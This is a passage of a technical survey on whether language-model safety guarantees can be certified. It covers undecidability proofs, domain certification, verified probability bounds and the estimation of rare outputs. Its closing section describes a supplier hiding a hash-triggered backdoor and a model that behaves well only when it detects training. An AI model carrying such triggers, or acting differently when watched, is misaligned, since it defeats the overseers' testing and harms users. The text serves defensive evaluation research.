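At every step, one block holds the automaton's current state distribution and all other blocks are 0. To see why, suppose this is true before the network reads a letter, and call the distribution $p$. Adding up the units for state $i$ over all blocks gives $p_i$, regardless of which block is active. Before ReLU, unit $(a,j)$ therefore receives

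$$(pM_a)_j - [w_t \neq a].$$

The number $(pM_a)_j$ is the probability that the automaton would be in state $j$ after reading $a$, so it is between 0 and 1. If $a$ is the letter the network has just read, the network subtracts nothing and ReLU returns the number unchanged. For every other letter, the network subtracts 1, so the result is at most 0 and ReLU returns 0. Only the block for the letter just read is now nonzero, and it holds $pM_{w_t}$, the automaton's new distribution.

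The start symbol sets up the first distribution. All units are 0 before the network reads it, and the symbol's bias adds $\pi$ to one arbitrarily chosen block. The network never reads this symbol again, because a text ends as soon as the network predicts it.

The forbidden token $x$ differs from every letter, so reading it subtracts 1 from every unit and sets them all to 0, where they remain. Without this rule, a prompt that contained $x$ could have an unintended effect.

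### From acceptance to the probability of the token

Let $A(u)$ be the probability that the automaton accepts the word $u$. After the prompt $u$, this is the sum of the units that belong to accepting states. The network gives $x$ the logit

$$z_t(x) = \alpha\left(\sum_{a,j} h_t(a,j) f_j - \lambda\right) = \alpha\,(A(u) - \lambda),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive rational number. Every other token and the end marker have logit 0. If there are $k$ of these other symbols, including the end marker, softmax gives $x$ the probability

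$$\frac{e^{\alpha(A(u)-\lambda)}}{e^{\alpha(A(u)-\lambda)} + k}.$$

This probability is $1/(k+1)$ if $A(u) = \lambda$, and it grows with $A(u)$. If the prompt contains $x$, the hidden state is 0 and the logit is $-\alpha\lambda$, so the probability is below $1/(k+1)$. Some prompt therefore gives $x$ a probability above $1/(k+1)$ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above $\lambda$. An algorithm for the all-prompts question would solve the emptiness problem, so no such algorithm exists.

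The network is consistent, because the logit of $x$ never exceeds $\alpha(1-\lambda)$. The termination probability is therefore always at least

$$\frac{1}{k + e^{\alpha(1-\lambda)}},$$

a fixed positive number. No unit ever leaves the range from 0 to 1.

Rabin's two-state automaton from the previous section shows the network at work. It has the letters 0 and 1, so the network has four units and $k = 3$. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the network changes as follows while it reads 1, 0, 1 and then $x$:

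| Symbol read | Block of 0 | Block of 1 | Sum over accepting states | Probability that $x$ comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start symbol | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.000015 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | (3/4, 1/4) | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3/8, 5/8) | 5/8 | 0.80 |
| $x$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.000015 |

A search cannot discard the prompt 10 because $x$ is unlikely after it, since one more token raises the probability from 0.0022 to 0.80.

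The all-prompts question also reduces to the emptiness problem, so the two are equally hard. A program can try all prompts, computing increasingly accurate approximations of the probability of $x$ after each, and halt if it finds a prompt that makes this probability greater than $c$. Condon and Lipton's construction turns this program into an automaton that accepts some word with high probability if and only if the program halts.

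### How few units are enough

The number of units is the number of states times the number of letters, so Rote's fixed automaton, which has seven states and six letters, needs 42. Only the start symbol's bias depends on the starting distribution, so this one network's update and output weights can stay fixed. The threshold is 1/8 because there are eight possible outputs: $x$, the six letters and the end marker.

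Automata with output values work just as well, because the network can use these values as $f$. With Rote's versions of six states, 24 or 30 units are enough:

| States | Letters | ReLU units | What varies between instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 42 | Start symbol's bias |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | Update weights and start symbol's bias |
| 6, with output values | 5 | 30 | Output weights of $x$ |
| 6, with output values | 4 | 24 | Update weights and output weights of $x$ |

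In the network with 30 units, the recurrent part is the same in every instance, and only the six output values vary. There is no general method for telling whether some prompt makes $x$ likely, even for someone who knows exactly how this network updates its state. For comparison, converting the universal network with 886 neurons to ReLU produces a network with 1,772.

### A version with a wide gap

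In these small networks, a successful prompt raises the probability of $x$ only slightly above the threshold. For the word puzzle in the previous section with the solution 1, 2, Rote's automaton accepts the solution with a probability about $7\cdot 10^{-20}$ above the cut-point. With $\alpha = 20$, the probability of $x$ would exceed the threshold of 1/4 by about $3\cdot 10^{-19}$, which is too small a difference to matter to a developer.

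Condon and Lipton's automata make the difference large. As Rote shows, two letters are enough for them, so $k$ is again 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.99 if the simulated machine halts, and accepts every word with probability below 0.01 if it doesn't. Let $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 20$. If the machine halts, then after some prompt the logit of $x$ is above $20\cdot 0.49 = 9.8$, and its probability is above

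$$\frac{e^{9.8}}{e^{9.8}+3} \approx 0.9998.$$

If the machine never halts, the logit is below −9.8 after every prompt, and the probability of $x$ is always below

$$\frac{e^{-9.8}}{e^{-9.8}+3} \approx 0.000018.$$

No algorithm can tell these two cases apart, so none can estimate, to within 0.49, the highest probability that any prompt gives $x$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ and a larger $\alpha$ bring the two values arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so the all-prompts question is undecidable for every fixed $c$ strictly between 0 and 1. The termination probability remains at least $1/(3+e^{10})$, or about 1 in 22,000.

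The result also holds if the developer wants to keep $x$ out of the whole reply, not just the next position. If the machine never halts, $x$ has probability below 0.000018 at each step of the reply. The network stops with probability about 1/3 at each step, so the reply has three steps on average, and the chance that $x$ appears anywhere in it is below 0.00006. If the machine halts, some prompt makes $x$ the first token of the reply with probability above 0.999.

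Condon and Lipton's automata can require an enormous number of units, but Gimbert and Oualhadj's method, with 15 states and six letters, would need only 90.

The hidden state can be sensitive to rounding even when the gap at the output is wide. If the machine halts after ten steps, the successful prompt consists of about $8\cdot 10^{60}$ copies of the machine's record, and each copy adds about $6\cdot 10^{-61}$ to the probability of the accepting state. In double precision, adding such a small number has no effect once the total reaches about $10^{-44}$. The rounded network would therefore never make $x$ likely, although the exact network does.

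In 2023, Yotam Wolf and colleagues proved that for any behaviour with a positive probability, some prompts trigger it, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. Their theorem assumes that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component whose texts differ enough for a prompt to shift the weight between them. A positive probability alone is not enough. If the machine in the gap version never halts, $x$ has a positive probability after every prompt, but no prompt raises it above 0.000018.

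### Networks that represent probabilistic automata

The all-prompts question is also undecidable for hidden Markov models, which follows from a construction Kiefer used for his theorem about distances. In the second of his two models, the probability that the special token $f_+$ follows a prefix $w$ is half the probability that the original automaton accepts $w$. Some prompt therefore gives $f_+$ a probability above 1/4 if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. Finding the most probable string is only NP-complete for the same class of models.

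Svete and colleagues proved that recurrent networks can represent every consistent generating automaton, but their theorem requires a more elaborate output layer than Chen and colleagues' networks have, so it does not directly transfer the result for automata to those networks. In their construction, the active block holds the joint probability of the text so far and each automaton state. These numbers shrink with every token, so the output layer has to divide them by their sum to obtain next-token probabilities. To match the automaton's probabilities exactly, it then either replaces softmax with sparsemax or applies a logarithm that can return minus infinity.

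The network for the all-prompts question avoids both steps. An accepting automaton does not generate the letters it reads, so its state probabilities always add up to one and need no rescaling. The token probability also doesn't have to equal the acceptance probability. It only has to increase with it, which a single linear output layer followed by softmax ensures.

Svete and colleagues also prove that networks with an ordinary multi-layer output can approximate every such automaton as closely as desired in total variation distance. Models that are close in this sense can still differ greatly on rare prompts. If a prompt has a prefix probability of 0.0005, one model could always continue it with $x$ and another never, and this would add at most 0.0005 to their distance. The all-prompts question for $c = 1/2$ can therefore have opposite answers for two models within 0.001 of each other.

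The question becomes decidable if each neuron can only be 0 or 1. Svete and Cotterell proved that such networks are equivalent to deterministic generating automata. Their construction, a version of one Marvin Minsky published in 1954, also has one neuron for each pair of a letter and a state. At each step, a neuron becomes 1 only if its state can follow the current one and its letter is the one just read. Because the automaton is deterministic, exactly one neuron meets both conditions. ReLU units can hold fractions, so a block of them can hold a distribution over states.

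A network with $D$ neurons of this kind has at most $2^D$ hidden states. A program can therefore answer the all-prompts question by listing the reachable states and looking up the probability of $x$ in each. Svete and Cotterell also show that representing probabilities takes more neurons than recognising strings. An arbitrary deterministic generating automaton with $N$ states requires a number of neurons proportional to $N$, because every state can have its own next-token distribution. For automata that only accept or reject strings, a number proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ is enough when the alphabet is fixed.

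### State-space models

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent model that researchers have proposed as an alternative to transformers. In Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, each layer updates its state by the rule

$$h_t = G(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + c(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is now the layer's input vector at step $t$, $G(x_t)$ is a matrix called the gate, and $c(x_t)$ is a vector. The update is linear in the previous state. A nonlinear function then turns the new state into the input for the next layer, but its result never returns to the state of its own layer.

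If the gate could be any matrix, a single layer could hold Rote's automaton in seven numbers, without separate blocks. The gate for each letter would be the transpose of the automaton's matrix for that letter, because $h_t$ is a column vector. Alsmann and Lange study two classes with more restricted gates. In time-invariant models, the gate is the same matrix for every input. In diagonal models, the gate can depend on the input but is zero off the diagonal, so each number in the state evolves separately.

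They ask whether a given model accepts any input at all, meaning that its output after the last token is 1. This satisfiability problem is undecidable for both classes. The proof starts from a two-counter machine, like Condon and Lipton's. Each token names an action of the machine, such as raising the first counter, and the state that the machine enters next. The bottom layer adds 1, −1 or 0 to each counter according to the action, so the actions "raise, raise, lower" give the values 1, 2 and 1. To test whether a counter $n$ is zero, the model can compute

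$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(n+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n)\right),$$

which is 1 for $n = 0$ and 0 for every positive whole number. The complete model accepts exactly the inputs that record a halting run. As in the emptiness theorem, the input has to supply the whole computation, and the model only checks it.

The models in this theorem accept or reject inputs rather than predict tokens. But if the output is 0 for every rejected input, one can turn such a model into a language model by setting the forbidden token's logit to 20 times the output, minus 10. Some prompt then makes the forbidden token likely exactly when the original model accepts some input.

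Alsmann and Lange also show how the difficulty changes under practical restrictions:

| Restriction | Diagonal models | Time-invariant models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Inputs of at most $n$ tokens, with $n$ written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Inputs of at most $n$ tokens, with $n$ written in binary | PSPACE-hard | NP-hard |
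| Constant number of bits per number | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Writing $n$ in unary means writing $n$ strokes, so the size of the problem grows as fast as the length limit. If a model with a constant number of bits accepts at least one input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model.

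The second row matters because the proofs from probabilistic automata need much more precision. Rabin's automaton can add a bit to its state with every letter, so a prompt of a million tokens may require a million bits, while a counter that goes up to a million needs only 20. Single-precision numbers, with 24 significant bits, can count exactly to about 16.8 million, which is enough to check the record of a fairly long computation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, a counter that rises by 1 stops at 256.

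### Which assumptions current models meet

Current recurrent models update their state once per token and use softmax to compute next-token probabilities, as the theorems assume. Those that normalise their last layer are also consistent, but the constructions above show that consistency doesn't make the all-prompts question easier.

Services that let users choose the entire prompt also match the assumption that any sequence of tokens is allowed. Many services put a fixed text before the user's message. The model processes this text first, so the text affects the answer only through the state in which it leaves the model. Adding such a text gives no general protection, because in Rote's fixed automaton the starting distribution alone determines whether a suitable word exists.

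A recurrent layer can read texts of any length, but deployed language models commonly have a limited context, as Alsmann and Lange note, so the assumption of unlimited length usually fails. Under such a limit, a program can in principle try every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. Because the problem is NP-complete, no known method is guaranteed to find a successful prompt quickly in every model.

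No deployed model uses exact arithmetic. A purely recurrent model with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states, so the all-prompts question is decidable even without a length limit. This is of little practical use because the number of states is so large. A model that stores a million 16-bit numbers in its state has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which store information about earlier tokens and use it at each new step. The undecidability results for state-space models also apply to hybrids that can pass a layer's input around its attention part, because setting the output weights of the attention layers to 0 leaves an ordinary state-space model. The argument from finitely many states does not carry over in the same way, because an attention layer that attends to the whole text stores more as the text grows. That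 argument does apply if each attention layer attends to only a fixed number of recent tokens, or if the whole model has a context limit.

All these proofs use hand-chosen weights, whereas a deployed model's weights come from training. Training might produce only models for which some method works, but such a method would have to use properties that the networks in these proofs lack.

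## What can be certified about forbidden outputs

A developer who promises that a model will never give a forbidden output a probability above $c$ could mean several things. A *named-string guarantee* covers one string $y$ and states that $R(y) \le c$. A *per-string guarantee* covers a whole set $F$ of forbidden strings and states that $R(y) \le c$ for each $y$ in $F$. A *total guarantee* limits the probability that the model writes anything in the set:

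$$R(F) = \sum_{y \in F} R(y) \le c$$

Each of these can apply to the replies after one fixed prompt or after every possible prompt. A fixed prompt adds no difficulty, because another network can start in the hidden state that the original network reaches after processing the prompt, and the strings it generates are then the replies.

Forbidden sets are usually infinite, since anyone can lengthen a harmful text by adding a harmless sentence. A guarantee therefore needs a program that checks whether a string belongs to the set. For a regular set, a finite automaton can do this in one pass. The texts that contain at least one phrase from a fixed list form a regular set, because the automaton only has to track how much of each phrase it has just read.

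Many harms have no exact test. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure, so the verifier *BEAVER* checks for patterns that a benchmark lists as insecure, and its guarantees cover only those patterns.

### Many unlikely versions of one harm

Suppose a model answers every request for a dangerous recipe with the same instructions, but at 20 places in the text it chooses at random between two synonyms. The instructions then have $2^{20}$ versions, slightly more than a million, each with a probability just below one in a million. This model satisfies the per-string guarantee for $c = 10^{-6}$, although it gives the recipe every time.

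A per-string guarantee is useful when the exact wording causes the harm, as with a password, a private address or a copied passage. If the meaning causes the harm, only a guarantee on the total probability of the forbidden strings limits it. The undecidability theorem for the best string problem applies to the per-string form, and the total form is even harder.

### Strings above a threshold in a regular set

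Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that the per-string guarantee is undecidable for regular sets. No algorithm can take any ReLU network, threshold $c$ and finite automaton and decide whether the automaton accepts some string to which the network gives a probability above $c$. Their proof uses an automaton that accepts every string, which turns the question into the best string problem.

This proof treats all strings as forbidden, so it does not cover narrower sets. A small change to Chen and colleagues' network gives the same result when only the strings that begin with a certain token $x$ are forbidden. The change adds $x$ to the alphabet and makes it affect the existing neurons in the same way as $a$. One extra neuron, which only the start symbol switches on, gives $x$ a logit of 20 at the first step and −10 at every later step. The network then begins almost every string with $x$ and afterwards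 behaves nearly as before. If the simulated machine never halts, no string that begins with $x$ has a probability above 0.02, but if it halts, one of them has a probability above 0.25. Deciding whether some forbidden string has a probability above 0.1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

For consistent networks, the per-string guarantee is decidable for every set whose members a program can recognise. The search for strings with probability above $c$ always ends, so a program can collect them all and check whether any is forbidden. If the set is regular, the program can also save work by dropping every prefix that cannot be extended to a forbidden string.

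### The total probability of a forbidden set

In the modified network, the forbidden texts have a total probability of about 0.02 if the machine never halts and almost 1 if it does. Therefore, no algorithm can approximate $R(F)$ for every ReLU network.

For a consistent network, an algorithm can approximate $R(F)$, the total probability of the forbidden strings, to any desired precision. It lists strings and keeps two running sums of their probabilities, one for the forbidden strings and one for all others. $R(F)$ is at least the first sum and at most one minus the second. The two sums together tend to 1, so these bounds converge, and the algorithm can eventually determine whether $R(F)$ is above or below $c$, unless the two are equal.

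That exception is enough to make the exact question undecidable, even when the logits are bounded. The following proof does not come from the literature. Take a network with the tokens $a$ and $b$ that simulates a machine $M$, keep all logits at 0, and add the halting signal to the logit of $b$. Let the forbidden texts be those that end in $b$. If $M$ never halts, the text is empty with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends in $a$ or $b$ equally often, so $R(F)$ is exactly 1/3. If $M$ halts after $T \ge 1$ steps, $b$ is more likely than $a$ at that one step, and

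$$R(F) \approx \tfrac13 + 0.061 \cdot \left(\tfrac23\right)^T.$$

The total is therefore above 1/3 if and only if $M$ halts.

A developer can avoid this difficulty by accepting a small margin. For every consistent network, a program can establish at least one of the statements "$R(F)$ is above 1/3" and "$R(F)$ is below 0.3334". The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. If a minimum termination probability is known, a program can calculate in advance which string lengths matter, but the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

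The following table shows what an algorithm can decide about each guarantee. The last column assumes a known bound on the logits, such as one that follows from the architecture.

| Guarantee | Any ReLU network | Consistent network | Network with bounded logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named string has probability at most $c$ | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Every string in an infinite forbidden set has probability at most $c$ | Undecidable | Decidable, but the network's size gives no computable limit on the search | Decidable, with a search limit known in advance |
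| The forbidden set has total probability at most $c$ | Undecidable, even approximately | Undecidable exactly, but computable to any accuracy | Undecidable exactly, but computable to any accuracy with a known search limit |
| Any of these guarantees holds after every prompt | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The last row follows from the theorem about all prompts and applies even to a single specified reply. In the network with the wide gap, the reply consisting only of $x$ has probability about 1/3 after some prompt if the simulated machine halts, and below 0.00001 after every prompt if it does not.

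### Proofs of violation and proofs of safety

Every violation of a guarantee in the table has a finite proof. For a per-string guarantee, the proof is a single forbidden string whose probability is too high. For a total guarantee, it is a finite list of forbidden strings whose probabilities add up to more than $c$. If the guarantee covers all prompts, the proof also includes the prompt. A search through all candidates eventually finds such a proof if there is one.

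For each undecidable entry in the table, every sound formal system leaves some safe networks that it cannot prove safe, as with equivalence.

One can describe such a network explicitly. Let the machine $M$ derive theorems of standard set theory one after another and halt if it finds a contradiction. The network that turns the halting signal into a high logit for $x$ makes $x$ likely after some prompt only if set theory is inconsistent. Mathematicians believe that set theory is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this network safe either.

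Some networks are easy to certify. If a network always gives $x$ a logit of −20 and the end marker a logit of 0, then the probability of $x$ never exceeds about 2 in a billion. Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular network, and developers can choose designs that come with a proof.

### Certificates from a trusted model

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a guarantee for all prompts by adding a check to the model's output. They had in mind a chatbot that should answer questions about one subject and nothing else. Their method, called VALID, uses two models. A capable general model $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and proposes a reply $y$. A small guide model $G$, whose training texts all come from the permitted subject, gives the reply a probability $G(y)$ without seeing the prompt. If the reply has $N$ tokens, the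 system accepts it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN,$$

where $k$ is a fixed number. If the reply fails the test, $L$ proposes another. After $T$ failures the system declines to answer.

In any one round, the system can output $y$ only if $L$ proposes it, which happens with probability $L(y|x)$, and only if this probability is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Over $T$ rounds, the combined system $M$ therefore satisfies

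$$M(y|x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The right-hand side does not contain the prompt, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound. The argument does not depend on how either model works internally, so it applies to recurrent networks as well as to the transformers in the experiments.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a model that gives every token of a reply a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on the subject and 0.01 if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio is then 1 per token for the permitted reply and about 3.3 for the other, so a threshold of $k = 2$ separates them. For an off-topic reply of 20 tokens and a single round, the bound is

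$$2^{40} \cdot 0.01^{20} = 0.04^{20} \approx 10^{-28}.$$

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes $L$ almost certain to write this reply, the ratio rises and the system rejects the reply.

In the medical version of the experiment, $L$ was Llama-3-8B, and $G$ was a model with 184 million parameters that the researchers trained from scratch on medical questions and answers. General-knowledge questions and answers served as the forbidden texts. For each of the three subjects they tested, the researchers set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. The bound was then below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the forbidden texts.

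The check rejects more correct answers when the guarantee is stricter. Without the check, the medical model correctly answered 73.4% of the questions in a standard test. When the researchers required a bound of $10^{-5}$ for every forbidden text in their sample, the share of questions with a correct and accepted answer fell to 66.7%. With a bound of $10^{-10}$, it was 47.7%.

These certificates give a separate guarantee for each text in a finite sample. Nobody can list all forbidden texts, so Emde and colleagues take the largest bound over the texts in their test set. Anyone can calculate the bound for another forbidden text, but it may be larger than that maximum.

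The researchers suggest that a service with 10 requests per second needs a bound of about $10^{-9}$ if it can tolerate one forbidden response a year. Such a service answers about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is reasonable for one forbidden text. If the set contains 1,000 texts and the probability of each reaches the bound, the same certificate allows about 315 forbidden responses a year.

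A total guarantee would follow if the threshold did not grow with length. If the system accepts a reply only when $L(y|x)$ is at most $K$ times $G(y)$, for a fixed number $K$, adding up the bounds over the forbidden set gives

$$M(F|x) \le T \cdot K \cdot G(F).$$

This turns an undecidable question about every prompt into a question about one model without a prompt. If the guide is consistent, an algorithm can answer that question to any accuracy. But $K$ has to be enormous. In the illustration, the ratio for a good reply doubles with every token and reaches about $10^{30}$ after 100 tokens, so Emde and colleagues let the threshold grow. The value of $k$ that best separated medical from other texts was 5.35, which allows a factor of about 41 per token. For a useful bound on the total probability of forbidden texts of 100 tokens, the guide would have to give those texts a total probability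 below $10^{-161}$.

A tax chatbot may correctly say "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but because the guide does not take the prompt into account, the system might accept the same reply to a question about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues also warn that a small guide often cannot distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. The method can therefore keep a model on its subject but probably cannot make its answers on that subject safe.

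### Near access-freeness

Emde and colleagues reject samples, an idea they took from a 2023 paper on copyright by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak. The paper's criterion, near access-freeness, compares a model with a safe model trained without access to the protected work. In its strict form, it requires that after a given prompt no output be more than a stated number of times as likely under the model as under the safe model.

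Two models can provide this safety for each other if their training sets have no protected work in common. Call their distributions after the prompt $q_1$ and $q_2$. The system draws a text $y$ from $q_1$ and accepts it with probability $q_2(y)/q_1(y)$, or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise it draws again. The accepted texts have the distribution

$$p(y) = \frac{\min(q_1(y), q_2(y))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \min(q_1(y), q_2(y)),$$

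so $p(y)$ is at most $1/Z$ times the probability under either model.

Suppose $q_1$ has memorised a passage and gives it a probability of 0.9, while $q_2$ gives it $10^{-30}$. If the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other texts, $Z$ is about 0.1. The combined system then outputs the passage with probability $10^{-29}$ and needs on average ten draws per accepted text. If the models disagree more, $Z$ is smaller, the guarantee is weaker and sampling takes longer.

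The same inequality holds for any set of texts, so the probability that the system outputs a text in $F$ is at most $1/Z$ times the probability that $q_2$ does. The bound therefore covers paraphrases. However, $q_2$ takes the prompt as input, so if a user pastes a protected passage and asks for a copy, both models may reproduce it, and the bound then allows the system to do the same. VALID's guide does not take the prompt as input, so pasting a passage there cannot raise the probability that the guide assigns to it.

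### Sound bounds for one prompt

A total guarantee is still possible without changing the model, for a fixed prompt and a maximum length. *BEAVER* uses a search that always extends the most probable unfinished reply and tracks the total probability of three groups: finished replies that pass the check, finished replies that fail it, and everything unresolved. If these totals are 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31, the probability of a forbidden reply is between 0.07 and 0.38. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and further search can only narrow them.

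The researchers verified 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary request from a safety benchmark with instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a forbidden reply was certainly above 0.1, safe if it was certainly at most 0.1, and open if the bounds allowed either. The replies had at most 32 tokens in the two tasks shown here.

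| Model and task | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, toxic text | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Verification took about two minutes per prompt, a moderate amount of time for short replies. The method left some cases open, and the recipe model with 20 free choices between synonyms is an extreme example of this problem. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search stops extending a prefix after the tenth choice, when its probability is about 0.00098. No reply is complete at that point, so the bounds are still 0 and 1, unless the first half of the recipe already counts as a violation.

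The researchers compared their search with a verifier that draws random replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget of 2,500 model runs, the verifier identified 34 risky prompts for Llama-3.3-70B and toxic text, while the search identified 279. This comparison exaggerates the search's advantage over ordinary statistics. The budget allows about 78 replies of 32 tokens. On average, at least three quarters of this model's replies were toxic, and 78 samples are more than enough to show with high confidence that such a rate is above 10%. The search's bounds are certain, though, while a statistical estimate can be wrong by chance.

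*BEAVER* uses statistics to extend its results from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. The researchers draw prompts at random, verify each one and compute a confidence interval for the share that the verifier would classify as risky. In the privacy task, a reply failed the check if it contained an email address from a leaked collection. For each of the five models tested, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky, at 95% confidence. This result does not apply to prompts outside the distribution.

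A limit of 32 tokens is far too short for models that write out long chains of reasoning, so *BEAVER* samples a chain and computes bounds only for the answer that follows it. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer still had a probability above 0.1 of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, a risk that a reader of the reasoning would have missed.

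The guarantees require access to the model's next-token probabilities and apply only to sampling at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. A related method by Nazeri and colleagues (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability of harmful content. According to *BEAVER*, this method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

### What random samples can show

The simplest test is to draw $N$ prompts from some distribution, run the model on each one and count the forbidden outputs. If the probability of a forbidden output is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 0.05 when $p$ is about $3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 3,000 independent samples contain no forbidden output, then $p$ is at most about 0.001, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the total probability of all the outputs that the checker recognises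 as forbidden, including paraphrases, and the test needs no access to the model's internals.

This bound is weak for a large service. A developer would need about 946 million clean samples, or three years' worth of requests, to show that the service with 315 million requests a year should expect at most one forbidden output a year. The result would also hold only for prompts from the same distribution as those tested, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random.

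Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate probabilities that are too small for this test. They estimated how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. The inputs came from eight simple distributions with independent tokens, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters. For each distribution and model, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then tested estimation methods limited to $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs.

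Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare event more likely. To correct for this, they weight each occurrence of the event at an input $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution.

Suppose a prompt consists of ten random digits and a forbidden token appears only if all ten are 7. The probability of this is $10^{-10}$. If we instead sample each digit with a 0.9 probability of being 7, the token appears in about 35% of samples. Each appearance then counts as $10^{-10}/0.9^{10}$, or about $2.9\cdot 10^{-10}$, and the average over all samples is close to $10^{-10}$.

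To find a good $q$, Wu and Hilton calculate which changes to the input would raise the logit of the chosen token. Like an attack on the model, this method searches for violations. If it finds no input that triggers the token, the estimate is 0, even though the true probability may be positive.

Another of their methods works without finding a trigger. It records the model's last internal vector, which determines the logits, for a set of ordinary inputs. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real vectors produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would make the chosen token the top prediction. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

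In the experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than this recombination, and both did better than plain sampling. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and each test covered a single output token. Wu and Hilton point out that developers worry about long outputs and sequences of actions, and that a filter could easily block a single token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticised the way these methods had been scored. The original score for an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ is

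$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, but an estimate of 0 has no finite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows outside an experiment. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates.

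They also adapt multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into stages. If one in ten cases passes each of nine stages, the event's probability is $10^{-9}$, but no stage requires a billion samples. At each stage, the program discards the internal vectors furthest from triggering the token, copies the others and changes the copies slightly at random. These changes follow a distribution that the researchers fitted to real internal vectors, so the estimate can be wrong if the fit is poor.

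When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was better than recombination for the one-layer and four-layer models and about as good for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could be better because it tends to estimate too high. It may therefore suit a developer who wants to avoid false reassurance. Neither method has a guaranteed limit on its error, so their estimates cannot serve as certificates.

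### Do worst-case theorems matter for trained networks?

A sceptic can object that theorems about networks with hand-chosen weights are weak evidence about trained ones. Worst-case theorems are often a poor guide to how hard problems are in practice. Programs routinely solve large instances of 3-SAT, although it is NP-complete, and exact search has found the most probable translation for thousands of sentences. *BEAVER* settled most of its toxicity prompts within a few hundred model runs.

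The objection is right about any particular model. None of the theorems implies that a given trained network is hard to certify, and nobody has shown that training produces the halting networks.

It is less convincing as a reason to expect certification to succeed. Realistic limits on precision and length do not remove the difficulty, because Marzouk and de la Higuera's NP-hardness result for strings of bounded length also holds for LSTMs and at finite precision. Easy average cases also help little when an attacker chooses the prompt. As Emde and colleagues report, attackers have circumvented many safeguards shortly after deployment, so trained models do respond badly to inputs that their developers' tests missed.

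Someone could also create hard cases deliberately. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number, and no known method can feasibly find a text that produces a given number. Wu and Hilton use it as an example of a case where searching for inputs fails, although estimating the probability of an output is easy.

A supplier could build a model that computes this function on the prompt and outputs a forbidden token only if the result equals a stored number. For a random prompt, the probability of a match is about 1 in $10^{77}$, so it would be correct to estimate the risk as negligible. But a supplier who chose a trigger prompt first and stored the function's value for it could produce the forbidden token at will. A guarantee for random prompts can therefore be true even if the model is unsafe when used by someone who knows the trigger.

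Training might also produce a model whose bad behaviour depends on rare signals. Wu and Hilton discuss a possible model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small. This test would require far better estimates than current methods provide.

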